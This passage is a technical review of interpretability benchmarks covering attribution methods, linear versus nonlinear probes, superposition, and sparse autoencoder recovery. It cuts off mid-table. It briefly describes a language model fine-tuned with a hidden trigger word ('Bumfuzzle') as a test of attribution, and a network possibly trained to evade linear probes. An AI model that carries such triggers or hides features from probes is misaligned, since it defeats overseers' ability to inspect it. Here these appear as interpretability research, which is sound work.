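*XAI-Units* defines the expected attribution by adding x first and c second. Adding x raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding c lowers it back to 0, so the correct scores are 1 for x and −1 for c.

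Gradient times input gives zero to both inputs, because the function is flat at (2, 1). Integrated gradients also gives zero to both. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline, the two ReLUs receive −99α and −101α, so they are off along the whole path. DeepLIFT gives zero too, because the hidden units have the same values as at the baseline. The Shapley value averages over both orders of adding the inputs. If c comes first, neither input has any effect, so the scores are half the effects in the other order, ½ and −½.

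The errors in the table are close to what these scores imply. According to XAI-Units' *datagenerator.conflicting* page, the default settings draw weights between −1 and 1 and switch on each cancellation with probability 0.5. If the weights are spread evenly, the squared effect of an input averages ⅓. A method that gives zero to both inputs of a cancelled pair should therefore have a mean squared error of ½ · ⅓ ≈ 0.167, and the three gradient-based methods had an error of 0.175. Exact Shapley values are off by half as much, so their mean squared error should be a quarter as large, or 0.042. Shapley value sampling, which estimates these values from random orderings of the inputs, had an error of 0.055.

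KernelSHAP also estimates Shapley values, so its error of 0.470 needs another explanation. The paper attributes this error to the linear model that KernelSHAP fits. But the XAI-Units guide has a smaller version of the unit, with three pairs of inputs instead of ten, on which KernelSHAP's error was only 0.045, compared with 0.031 for Shapley value sampling and 0.142 for DeepLIFT. A more likely cause is that KernelSHAP used too few samples for twenty inputs.

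Shapley values can completely miss a conflict, too. *CAFE* (2023) gives the example of a network that outputs 1 when two yes/no inputs match and 0 when they differ, such as f = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). At (1, 1), the inputs cancel inside both ReLUs, and integrated gradients gives zero to each. The Shapley value of x₁ is ½(1 − 0) + ½(0 − 1) = 0, as is that of x₂. Each input raises the output when added in one order and lowers it in the other, and a single number can't show both effects. The attribution method in *Hidden conflicts in neural networks and their implications for explainability*, also called CAFE, therefore reports positive and negative influences separately.

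### One function with two right answers

In the interaction unit, a continuous input x has one weight when c is 0 and another when c is 1. If these weights are 0.5 and 0, the function is the same as the cancellation in the conflict unit. But *XAI-Units* reverses the order here, adding c first and then x. At x = 2 and c = 1, neither step changes the output, so the expected attributions are both 0.

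Gradient-based methods that give zero to both inputs would thus be wrong in one unit and right in the other, for the same function at the same point. Shapley values would be half wrong in both. The perfect scores for gradients on interactions and their poor scores on conflicts therefore partly result from how the designers chose to split the credit.

The pertinent negative unit is meant to check that a method credits an input whose value of zero matters, such as the heart rate of a patient whose heart has stopped. But the paper defines the expected attribution as the change in output when the input is set to zero. If the input is already zero, the expected attribution is also zero, so a method can get a perfect score while giving the heart rate no credit.

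The uncertainty unit avoids such disputes, because an input that can't affect the prediction should get no credit under any reasonable definition. Six of the seven methods gave these inputs zero in the handcrafted network, but DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9. The team traced the error to Captum, a popular library of attribution methods, which applied a normalisation step to the probabilities after the softmax. The original DeepLIFT paper recommends applying this step to the class scores before the softmax. When the team did so, the error fell to zero.

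### Would training ever produce these networks?

One objection to handcrafted networks is that nobody uses them. The colour detector responds fully to a green value of 127 and not at all to 128, and the cancellation above needs a weight 200 times larger than its neighbour. Training might never produce such weights, so a method could fail a benchmark because of a construction its users will never encounter, or pass because the construction is unusually tidy.

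*AttributionLab* replies that researchers usually present attribution methods as working for any network of a certain type, so a single failure on such a network refutes the claim, however that network's weights were set. It adds that passing the test doesn't prove the claim. The argument is sound against claims of universal reliability, but it doesn't help a user who only wants to know whether a method works on trained networks.

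The team also applied the methods to VGG16, an image network trained on ImageNet photographs, and compared LIME's segmentations on a vision transformer. They found similar patterns, with integrated gradients highlighting different objects when the baseline changed and LIME's maps looking cleaner with SAM. These visual checks show that the settings matter for real networks too, but not which map is right, because nobody knows which pixels the trained networks used. The paper acknowledges that its designed networks do not fully resemble trained ones, and it leaves out designed transformers, which other researchers have built by compiling programs into weights.

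*XAI-Units* defends its hand-built networks by arguing that only a designed network is guaranteed to follow the intended rule. It also argues that the behaviours it builds in occur in practice. For example, a normal temperature usually suggests that a patient is at low risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. Finally, it notes that the library includes trained networks for comparison.

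The trained networks provide the best evidence on the objection, and they partly support it. On conflicts, the error of integrated gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060, which is about the same as the error of Shapley value sampling. The paper suggests that training spreads a conflict over many units, so fewer signals are cut off completely.

A smoother rule would have the same effect. For f = 0.5x(1 − c), which matches the handcrafted network whenever c is 0 or 1, integrated gradients at (2, 1) gives ½ and −½, the same as the Shapley value, while gradient times input gives 0 and −1. The predicted errors of 0.042 and 0.083 are in the right order and not far below the reported 0.060 and 0.108. So integrated gradients fails completely only with the handcrafted wiring, but it still disagrees with the expected attribution after training.

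The change went the other way on interactions, where integrated gradients had no error on the handcrafted networks but an error of 0.084 on the trained ones. Shapley value sampling hardly changed, going from 0.073 to 0.074. This makes sense because the Shapley value with a zero baseline depends only on the network's output when each input is either present or set to zero. Integrated gradients also depends on the network's behavior when c is neither 0 nor 1, which the training data don't constrain.

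But trained networks bring back the original problem. On the conflict data, their predictions had a mean squared error of 0.160, so they had not learned the rule exactly. Some of the attribution error must come from the networks rather than the methods, and the score doesn't show how much.

The image units in *XAI-Units* have the same limitation, because they come with no handcrafted network. When shapes and backgrounds were paired evenly, three gradient-based methods placed about 95% of their attribution on the shape in a convolutional network, but about 70% in a vision transformer. The transformer may have used the background more, or the methods may work less well on it.

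For text, the team fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". The score compares the attribution on this trigger word with the positive attribution on the other words. On an aggressively trained version of the model, ablation scored 1.000, Shapley value sampling 0.669 and integrated gradients 0.040. This version solved only 8% of a set of school maths problems, compared with about 50% for a milder version. The methods ranked in the same order on the milder version, but the best score was 0.078.

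## A text classifier with one feature stored nonlinearly

The benchmarks above mostly score inputs, such as columns, pixels and words. A network also computes its own features and stores them in its hidden layers, where different features can be encoded differently. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, trained a small network like this for its 2026 public competition, *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*. The network detects eight yes/no features of a short text. At one hidden layer, seven of the eight are encoded linearly. Entrants had to find the eighth, explain its geometry, and then train a network with an even stranger encoding. Several managed the last task.

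The network's pretrained sentence encoder, whose weights stay fixed, turns the text into 384 numbers. A five-layer MLP then turns those numbers into eight probabilities, one for each feature. The features are number, question, colour, food, sentiment, country, person and body part, and one text can have several of them. For example, "Do they eat rice in Japan?" is a question that mentions a food and a country. The layer that stores one feature nonlinearly has 64 units, each followed by a ReLU.

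This puzzle is not a peer-reviewed benchmark, and the measurements come from entrants' own write-ups. BlueDot lists more than 100 correct submissions. The seven linear features serve as an internal control because they sit in the same layer and come from the same texts as the eighth. A method that finds all seven but misses the eighth has probably failed because of the encoding. XAI-TRIS had no such control, since its shapes differed in strength as well as encoding.

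### Finding the odd feature

One entrant trained two probes for each feature, a linear one and a small MLP with one hidden layer. The metric was AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random text with the feature higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On seven features, both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995. On "country", the linear probe's AUC was 0.487 and the MLP probe's was 0.987.

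The layer had to contain the country information in some form, because the later layers receive nothing else and still predict country correctly for more than 95% of texts. The entrant first checked whether the later layers might compute country from two other features, for example by predicting it when exactly one of food and person is present. None of the 63 combinations tested (AND, OR and XOR for each of 21 pairs) matched the country label on more than 51.2% of texts.

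The entrant then tried several ways of reading country from the activations:

| Rule for reading country | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.487 |
| Length of the activation vector (shorter means country) | 0.79 |
| Quadratic rule on eight main directions of variation | 0.973 |
| Square of the projection on the food direction | 0.976 |
| MLP probe | 0.987 |

The quadratic rule could use squares and products as well as sums. It gave one axis more than three times the weight of any other, and that axis had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the direction the linear probe had found for food. The squared projection onto the food direction alone predicted country almost as well as the MLP probe did.

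So one direction carries two features, even though texts about countries are about as likely to mention food as other texts. In a sample of 1,500 texts, each of the four combinations of country and food occurred between 365 and 386 times.

### Three descriptions of one shape

Entrants described the encoding in three ways: as the size of the food projection, as an XOR with food, and as distance from a centre. An idealised example shows how these fit together. The numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Let p be the projection on the food direction, with these four equally common values:

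| | Food mentioned | No food mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Country mentioned | +1 | −1 |
| No country mentioned | +3 | −3 |

The sign of p gives food. Its size gives country, because the square of p is 1 when a country is present and 9 when none is.

The XOR description comes from looking at the two columns separately. Among texts that mention food, mentioning a country lowers p from 3 to 1. Among the others, it raises p from −3 to −1. A linear probe trained on either column alone would work perfectly, but the two probes would have opposite signs. Multiplying p by the sign for food gives 1 or 3, which a threshold at 2 separates. An entrant did this with the real activations, and the accuracy of a linear probe rose from 43% to 93%. This is the product encoding from the hand-worked examples, with the food sign as one of the factors. This encoding is consistent with the failed search for label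 combinations, because the country label is still independent of the food label and only its encoding in the layer depends on food.

For the third description, another entrant trained a probe that compressed the 64 activations into two coordinates before predicting country. On that plane, texts that mention a country lie near the centre and the others lie further out. The angle around the centre predicted food and sentiment with about 98% accuracy but country with only 46%. In an idealised version, country texts sit at (±1, ±1) and the rest at (±3, ±3), where the first sign gives food and the second gives sentiment. The distances from the centre are then 1.4 and 4.2. The first coordinate alone is again ±1 for country texts and ±3 for the rest, so one axis nearly suffices. The entrant's probe reached 97.3% accuracy with two coordinates and 94.7% with one.

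One entrant regarded the shared axis as superposition, a way for the network to save space, but that seems doubtful because the layer has 64 dimensions for eight features. Another suspected that the network's makers had trained it to defeat linear probes at this layer. That would fit the results in the adjacent layers, where linear probes predict country with 99% accuracy one layer earlier and 96% one layer later. A user who probed every layer would have found the feature with linear probes alone, though not at the layer where it is hidden.

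### Why the linear probe finds nothing

In the idealised example, p averages zero both when a country is present, because +1 and −1 cancel, and when none is. A linear probe trained in the usual way relies on a difference between these averages. *LEACE* (2023) calls a feature linearly guarded when no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any of the usual convex loss functions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that this holds exactly when the class averages are equal.

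The LEACE method removes a feature from activations by making the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. In the idealised example, the averages are already equal, so the method would change nothing. The network could still use country information, because p² would still reveal country perfectly.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out, though, that equal averages don't guarantee an AUC of 0.5. Suppose one class has the values −1, −1 and 2 and the other has 1, 1 and −2. Both average zero, but the first class has the larger value in five of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.56. In the idealised puzzle, the AUC is exactly 0.5 because each class is also symmetric around zero.

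Two other entrants' linear probes scored 43% and about 44.5% accuracy on country, worse than guessing. This can happen when the class averages match over the whole dataset. If country texts lie slightly to one side in the training portion, they must lie to the other side in the test portion. A probe that fits this accidental difference then gets more than half of the test texts wrong.

### Attribution on a squared projection

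To see what attribution methods would return, let the country output in the idealised example be f = 4 − p². This output is positive when p is between −2 and 2, so it classifies all four cases correctly. Its gradient is −2p. The table uses a baseline of zero.

| Text | p | f | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, food | +1 | 3 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Country, no food | −1 | 3 | +2 | −2 | −1 |
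| No country, food | +3 | −5 | −6 | −18 | −9 |
| No country, no food | −3 | −5 | +6 | −18 | −9 |

The signed gradients cancel over the four texts, as they did for the product. Their absolute values don't cancel, but they can still mislead a user who looks for large gradients, because the gradient has size 6 when no country is present and only 2 when one is. It shrinks to zero at the centre, where f is highest.

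Integrated gradients gives −1 and −9. Ablation and the Shapley value give the same scores, because with only one input all three equal f(p) − f(0). The scores correctly describe that change, but both are negative, so p appears to count against "country" even in texts that mention one. This happens because the zero baseline, though it looks neutral, produces the strongest country signal the function can give, f(0) = 4. Replacing p with its average over the data doesn't help, since that average is also zero.

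A baseline of p = 2, on the boundary between the two answers, gives 3 for texts with a country and −5 for the rest, which is what most users would expect. But p = 2 is a poor baseline for food because it already indicates that food is present, and the neutral value for food is zero. No single value of p is neutral for both features, so a researcher who wants sensible signs has to choose a baseline for each output.

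Gradients are more useful here for finding the direction than for scoring it. In the full layer, p = d·a, where d is the food direction and a is the activation, so the gradient with respect to the activations is −2pd. Every text's gradient therefore lies on the same line, pointing either along d or opposite to it. The average gradient is zero, but the average of the squared gradients is not. AGOP-IxG, the filtered gradient method tested on tabular data, uses the same kind of average.

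The entrant who found the plane tried this on the real network. Across texts, 97.3% of the variation in the gradients of the country output lay in two dimensions, which the entrant found without a probe or the true labels. The plane they span overlapped strongly with the plane from the best probe, scoring 0.757 on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random planes about 0.18.

An SAE could also miss the feature. In the idealised example, the simplest sparse description uses one latent for the positive side of the food axis and one for the negative side, each active at strength 1 or 3. Country affects only how strongly a latent fires, so a researcher who labelled latents by the texts that activate them most would label these two "food" and "no food". A trained SAE might find a different solution.

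### The gap between two probes

Several researchers measure how nonlinear an encoding is by subtracting a linear probe's score from an MLP probe's score. This gap is 0.987 − 0.487 = 0.5 for country and at most 0.001 for the other features. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) applies the same comparison to a model that represents sounds. Its MLP probe has only 64 hidden units, so that any gap likely reflects the representation and not the power of the probe.

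That precaution matters because a nonlinear probe may compute the answer itself. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) prefers linear probes for this reason. If a layer stored food and person linearly but the network never compared them, an MLP probe trained to detect "exactly one of the two" would succeed where a linear probe failed. The gap would suggest a hidden feature that the network doesn't have. The search through 63 label combinations ruled out the simplest versions of this mistake for country.

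Another precaution is to train the same probes on random labels. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) assigns each word a random class and, for both kinds of probe, subtracts the accuracy on these labels from the accuracy on the real ones before comparing the probes. This corrects for memorisation, but it wouldn't detect a probe that computes "exactly one of food and person", because random labels don't follow any such rule and the probe would do badly on them.

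Poor training is unlikely to explain why the linear probe failed on country, because the probe worked on the seven linear features in the same layer. Those features are less informative about the MLP probe, because a linear score of 0.995 leaves almost no room for a more powerful probe to do better.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) treats a large gap as a warning that steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations to change the output, is unlikely to work. The idealised example shows why. Adding 2 to p moves the values −3, −1, +1 and +3 to −1, +1, +3 and +5. The first text becomes a country text, the third stops being one, and the other two don't change category. The number of country texts therefore stays at two, whereas dividing p by 3 would turn all four into country texts.

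But that study's gap differs somewhat from the one in the puzzle, because its linear score comes from applying the model's own output weights to the activations, without training a linear probe. A perfectly linear feature would also produce a gap if it were stored along a direction that those weights don't read.

### Decodability is not use

The puzzle has an unusually clear example of information that a probe can read but the network doesn't use. Just before the layer's ReLU, country is encoded linearly as well as radially. The entrant who found the plane traced the linear copy to 53 of the 64 units, whose values were negative for nearly every text. A linear probe on those 53 units alone predicted country with 98.1% accuracy. The ReLU sets those negative values to zero, so for nearly every text the rest of the network never receives the linear copy.

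A linear probe would decode country very well from the layer before the ReLU, but this encoding has almost no effect on the answer. A negative unit has zero gradient and a zero ablation score, because the ReLU outputs zero for any negative input and still outputs zero when the unit is ablated.

To test what the network does use, one entrant ran distributed alignment search, which looks for a coordinate that can be swapped between inputs to swap the model's answer. The search found one coordinate at the layer, and patching it flipped the network's predictions.

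The entrant who had found the plane moved each text towards or away from the plane's centre, keeping the text's angle and the other 62 dimensions fixed. Moving texts without a country inwards flipped the country prediction for 82.1% of them, and moving texts with a country outwards flipped it for 99.2%. The other seven predictions changed in about 1% of cases. The network therefore uses distance from the centre to predict the country feature and for little else.

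When the same entrant gave every text the same average position on the plane, accuracy on country fell to 50.1%, which confirms that no usable copy of the feature remains elsewhere. But in the idealised example, setting p to zero makes f equal 4 for every text, so the network would predict "country" with high confidence every time and be right on half of them. If the real average also lies in the central region, the edit added the feature to every text rather than making the network's predictions about country uncertain.

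Even when a feature is encoded linearly, being able to decode it doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a linear probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while it was instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used an SAE to split the activations into 16,384 latents, then ranked the latents by how closely each matched the probe's direction and, separately, by the gradient of the model's output. Only 12 latents appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

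They then removed 16 latents at a time and counted how often the model's answer changed, averaging over five runs:

| Latents removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, found by a learned selection | 17.6% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the probe had found something the model used. But how closely a latent matched that direction was a poor guide to whether it mattered, partly because a latent can match the direction and hardly ever be active. The gradient ranking has the same weakness, because removing a latent with a large gradient and an activation near zero changes almost nothing. The example of the two investments shows the same difference between the gradient and gradient times input.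 The learned selection took activation into account and did much better, although the experiment covers only one main model, layer and SAE.

A failed probe doesn't prove that a network doesn't use a direction, either. Researchers can make a language model perform a certain task by adding a function vector to its activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tests these vectors on 72 combinations of model and task. In ten of them, steering worked even though reading the activations through the model's output weights did not reveal the answer. An MLP probe recovered the answer in five of the ten, which suggests a nonlinear encoding. In the other five, none of the decoders recovered it. The vector may start a computation that later layers finish, in which case the answer would not yet exist at the layer the decoders read.

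## More features than dimensions

The BlueDot network had more dimensions than it needed, but language models probably have far more features than dimensions, so some features have to overlap. Several benchmarks create this shortage on purpose. Some test whether attribution methods can tell real connections between features from false ones that the overlap adds. Others test whether SAEs can recover the feature directions.

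### How a shortage of room creates overlap

The toy network that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 takes n features as input, squeezes them into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and tries to rebuild them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

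Without the ReLU, the best network stores the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are. A network with the ReLU can store more features as they become sparser. When five features were always active, a two-dimensional network stored only the two most important. When the features were zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. When they were zero 90% of the time, it stored all five.

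Two equally important features in one dimension, each active with probability p, are enough to show why. The network can store the first feature perfectly and always guess the average for the second, which gives an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can give the two features weights of 1 and −1. It then makes an error only when both are active, because they partly cancel and both values come out too low by the smaller value. The expected error is p²/3.

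Sharing the dimension is therefore better when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, sharing makes the error nine times smaller, but at p = 1 it makes the error four times larger. The threshold drops to 0.16 if the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks switch abruptly between arrangements like these as sparsity and importance change, which they call a phase change.

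Later benchmarks often skip this step and use randomly drawn overlapping directions, so the experimenter can directly control how crowded the space is.

### False connections between features

Even when the right directions are known, the weights that connect overlapping features still interfere. Olah and colleagues built a toy model in 2025 to show this. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the model to compare attribution methods, including one of their own.

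The data follow the rule y = ReLU(Ax − 0.1), with 128 inputs and 128 outputs. The matrix A consists of eight separate blocks that each connect 16 inputs to 16 outputs. Within a block, each possible connection exists with probability 0.1 and has a random strength between 0 and 1. That makes about 205 connections out of a possible 16,384. Each input is active 30% of the time.

The network has to pass everything through 16 dimensions:

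h = W_down x, ŷ = ReLU(W_up h + b).

In the product U = W_up W_down, the entry Uᵢⱼ is the effective strength of the connection from input j to output i. Arora and colleagues call these entries virtual weights. Ideally U would equal A, but 16 dimensions are too few for that.

Suppose each input has a random direction of length one in those 16 dimensions. Two such directions typically overlap by about ±0.25 (1/√16). If output 1 should respond only to input 1, the obvious solution is to read along input 1's direction. The virtual weight from input 1 is then 1, but the weights from the other 127 inputs are typically around 0.25 in size instead of zero. (The −½ readouts in the triangle of three features arose the same way.) Training can shrink these interference weights but not remove them all, since each output has only 16 adjustable weights to control 128 connections.

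Interference weights change the network's output, so crediting them is right under model ground truth and wrong under data ground truth. The same is true of suppressor variables, but a suppressor helps the network, while many interference weights are a harmful side effect of representing more features than it has dimensions.

Arora and colleagues departed from the original description in one respect. They kept W_down frozen, because this reproduced the reported behaviour most reliably.

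### Telling real weights from interference

The original work compared four scores for the connection from input j to output i:

- The virtual weight Uᵢⱼ itself.
- ERA, which multiplies Uᵢⱼ by the average of xⱼ, counting xⱼ as zero whenever output i is off.
- TWERA, which multiplies Uᵢⱼ by an average of xⱼ that gives more weight to cases where output i is strong.
- Coactivation frequency, which is how often the input and the output are active together.

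Arora and colleagues added expected gradients and two versions of Matryoshka attribution. Expected gradients is integrated gradients with the path sampled at random points. Matryoshka attribution learns a score for every weight. Each training step draws a random budget k, uses a soft mask to keep roughly the k highest-scored weights while shrinking the others towards zero, and then adjusts the scores to reduce the network's loss. One version trains with SGD and the other with Adam. The team ran 3,000 steps with one example per step.

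The paper reports the results as curves and describes them in words, for three different definitions of the right answer:

| Right answer | Reported outcome |
|---|---|
| The real connections in A | Expected gradients best |
| Change in loss from altering one weight at a time | Expected gradients and both Matryoshka versions close to perfect |
| Loss when only the top k weights remain | Matryoshka with Adam best |

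On the first two, the paper says the added methods "vastly outperform" the four original scores. (It calls the winner on the first "Stepless IG", which is evidently expected gradients, as no other method in the comparison fits the name.)

Arora and colleagues are testing their own method, and it clearly wins only on the measure it trains on. Expected gradients, an older method, did at least as well on the other two measures, so the evidence for methods that use gradients of the loss doesn't depend on the new method's success.

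Those methods also use more information, because the loss compares the output with the correct answer, which comes from A. The original four scores use only weights and activations. They are about the same for an interference weight of 0.3 and a real weight of 0.3, because all the inputs are equally common. But removing the real weight should usually raise the loss, while removing the interference weight may well lower it. The reference score in the second row also uses the loss, so it agrees better with methods that do too.

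Arora and colleagues point out that this reference ignores interactions. If two interference weights usually cancel each other, removing either one hurts the network, so both look important, although removing both would do little harm. The team added the third measure for this reason.

On the third measure, Matryoshka attribution with Adam reached a lower loss than what the paper calls the true model. This must mean the trained network with all its weights, since the rule itself makes no errors. The loss can be lower because setting single entries of U to zero usually produces a matrix that no network with 16 hidden dimensions could have. The top-ranked weights therefore do the task better than the network does, so they are useful for understanding the task but describe the network less faithfully.

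### Recovering the directions

All these methods used prior knowledge of which inputs and outputs were the features. In a language model, researchers have to find the features first, usually with SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso test SAEs on activations whose true feature directions are known.

Their standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 features active at a time. The most common features are active up to 40% of the time, and the rarest about once in 2,000 activations. The dataset arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 family trees, with four children per parent and three levels below the root. A child can be active only if its parent is, as with "golden retriever" and "dog", and two children of the same parent are never active together. The features also have weak random correlations.

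Each SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of true features. The designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents:

- The standard SAE penalises the total size of the latents.
- BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of latents per activation, averaged over a batch.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka SAEs require the first few latents to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group, and so on. (They share the nesting idea with Matryoshka attribution but are a separate method.)
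- Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use three main scores. Explained variance, which measures reconstruction, is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the activations, so a perfect score is 1. F1 and cosine similarity after one-to-one matching measure recovery. The cosine score averages only over the matched pairs, so 4,096 latents could still score 1.

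Matryoshka SAEs scored best on recovery but reconstructed the activations poorly, while matching pursuit had the best reconstruction and poor recovery. The best F1 was only about 0.88. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision.

Linear probes on the same activations had an average F1 of 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. Superposition didn't stop them because the interference between features is small compared with each feature's own signal. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√768 ≈ 0.036. With 34 features active at a strength of about 4.5 each, the interference on any one readout has a standard deviation of √34 · 4.5 · 0.036 ≈ 0.95, while the feature itself adds 4.5. So the features are easy to read with labels to train on, but the SAEs have to find the feature directions without labels.

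### What more superposition does

The team then kept the 16,384 features and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Overlap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions, so the average overlap with the closest neighbour, 0.15 in the standard dataset, is about 0.26 with 256 dimensions and 0.11 with 1,536. The number of features matters much less. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in the roughly 2,000 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, would overlap about as much as those in their standard dataset.

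As superposition increased, explained variance rose for matching pursuit and fell for every other design. But matching pursuit's recovery scores got worse, so it was evidently using overlaps between directions to fit the activations more closely without finding the features behind them. With 4,096 latents in only 256 dimensions, some latent nearly always points towards whatever remains unexplained. A procedure that searches for that latent at every step will reconstruct the activations well even if its latents are wrong.

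Correlated features can also lead SAEs to learn wrong directions, even when the true directions don't overlap. Suppose a parent feature and a child feature have perpendicular directions, both have strength 1, and the child is active in a quarter of the cases where the parent is. An SAE with too few latents has only one for the pair. If that latent points exactly along the parent, the average squared error is 0.25. Tilting it towards the child, to a cosine of 0.96 with the parent, reduces the error to 0.17. The training objective therefore favours the tilted latent over the parent's true direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard such mixing as a fault that better designs should overcome, since SAEs for real language models probably also have fewer latents than there are true features.

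### Good reconstruction without the true features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. The features activate independently, with 20 active on average. Each SAE has as many latents as there are features, so it has no need to mix them, and is set to use 20 active latents. A feature counts as recovered if some latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

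When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200. TopK, an older design that keeps exactly the 20 largest latents for every activation, recovered 99.9%.

In a second version, the most common feature was active about 6% of the time and the least common about three times in a million. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

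Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeds because its fixed limit leaves less room for other solutions. That is plausible, but TopK recovered the directions even though the limit doesn't match the data exactly. The true number of active features varies between activations, with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

The gap between reconstruction and recovery has a different cause in each version. In the unequal version, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing all the other features.

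That can't be the reason when all features are equally common. In that case, the likely cause is that 20 latents chosen from 3,200 can fit almost any activation in 100 dimensions. Even if the latents pointed in random directions unrelated to the true features, the one closest to a given activation would have a cosine of about 0.36 with it. Subtracting its contribution would remove 0.36², or 13%, of the activation's squared length. If a one-at-a-time search removed the same share of the remainder at each of 20 steps, it would explain 1 − 0.87²⁰, or about 94%. Later steps would probably remove somewhat less, and most SAEs choose all their latents at once, which is less efficient. But an explained variance of 0.67 doesn't prove that the latents mean anything.

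Interference is also much stronger in this test than in the standard dataset of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The false signal on each readout has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5, compared with a typical feature strength of 1. Even if all the true directions were known, roughly 50 inactive features would have readouts above 1 by chance, while only 20 features are active. TopK's 99.9% therefore shows that it found the directions, but not that its latents activate at the right times.

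### Random directions in a real model

Korznikov and colleagues then looked for the same gap in Gemma-2-2B, where nobody knows the true features. They trained SAEs with parts fixed at random values and compared them with ordinary SAEs on common quality scores. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three runs. Sparse probing measures how well a single latent predicts a concept, such as a profession. Causal editing measures whether swapping latents can change one fact about a subject, such as Paris, without changing other facts about it.

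| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper concludes that the random baselines match the trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every score. Its headline comparison takes the sparse probing score from the SAE with fixed directions and the causal editing score from the SAE whose directions were kept near their initial values.

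The baseline that did best on causal editing is also not fully random. Its directions only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points. A direction that meets this rule can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 would mean the SAE had learned a lot about that feature. The baselines with fully fixed parts are the stricter test, and they did clearly worse on causal editing. On sparse probing, fixed random directions came close to the trained SAE, probably because one of the SAE's 73,728 latents will match a concept fairly well by luck.

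TopK SAEs showed a similar pattern in Gemma-2-2B, where random versions scored almost as well as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK succeeded on planted features because the data was simplified. But by their own argument, these scores can't show whether an SAE has found the true features, so the scores are not evidence that TopK failed to find them in Gemma.

### Two rankings of the same designs

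The two teams disagree about which design is best, even on the same data. Korznikov and colleagues trained their four designs on the dataset of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso and measured the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest latents:

| Design | 20 active latents | 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
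| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka came last here but first in the original test, which did not include plain TopK. The two tests also score recovery differently, since only the original requires each feature to have its own latent, but training may matter more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many Matryoshka latents rarely activated when few were allowed to be active, so they changed the training objective to revive them. If the second team trained Matryoshka SAEs without that change, their low scores may be weak evidence about the design itself. A fair comparison would add plain TopK to the original test and keep the original settings.

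### Which quality scores track recovery

Researchers can't measure recovery on a real model, so they use substitutes such as sparse probing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* checks some of these substitutes on planted features. Its author, David Chanin, who also co-developed the dataset, trained 35 SAEs (five designs at seven levels of sparsity) and compared each substitute with true recovery.

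Besides sparse probing, he tested two scores based on removing latents. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents that most affect a probe for one class and checks whether probes for related classes still work. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on data where two features always occur together. It removes the latents most associated with the unwanted feature and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.

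The table gives rank correlations with the cosine score for recovery. A good substitute for that score should have a high positive correlation on features common enough for the SAE to learn. The rows for rare features are controls, where the correlation should be near zero. "Few", "more" and "most" mean 1, 4 and 16 latents for sparse probing, and 10, 100 and 500 for the other two.

| Substitute | Few latents | More | Most |
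|---|---|---|---|
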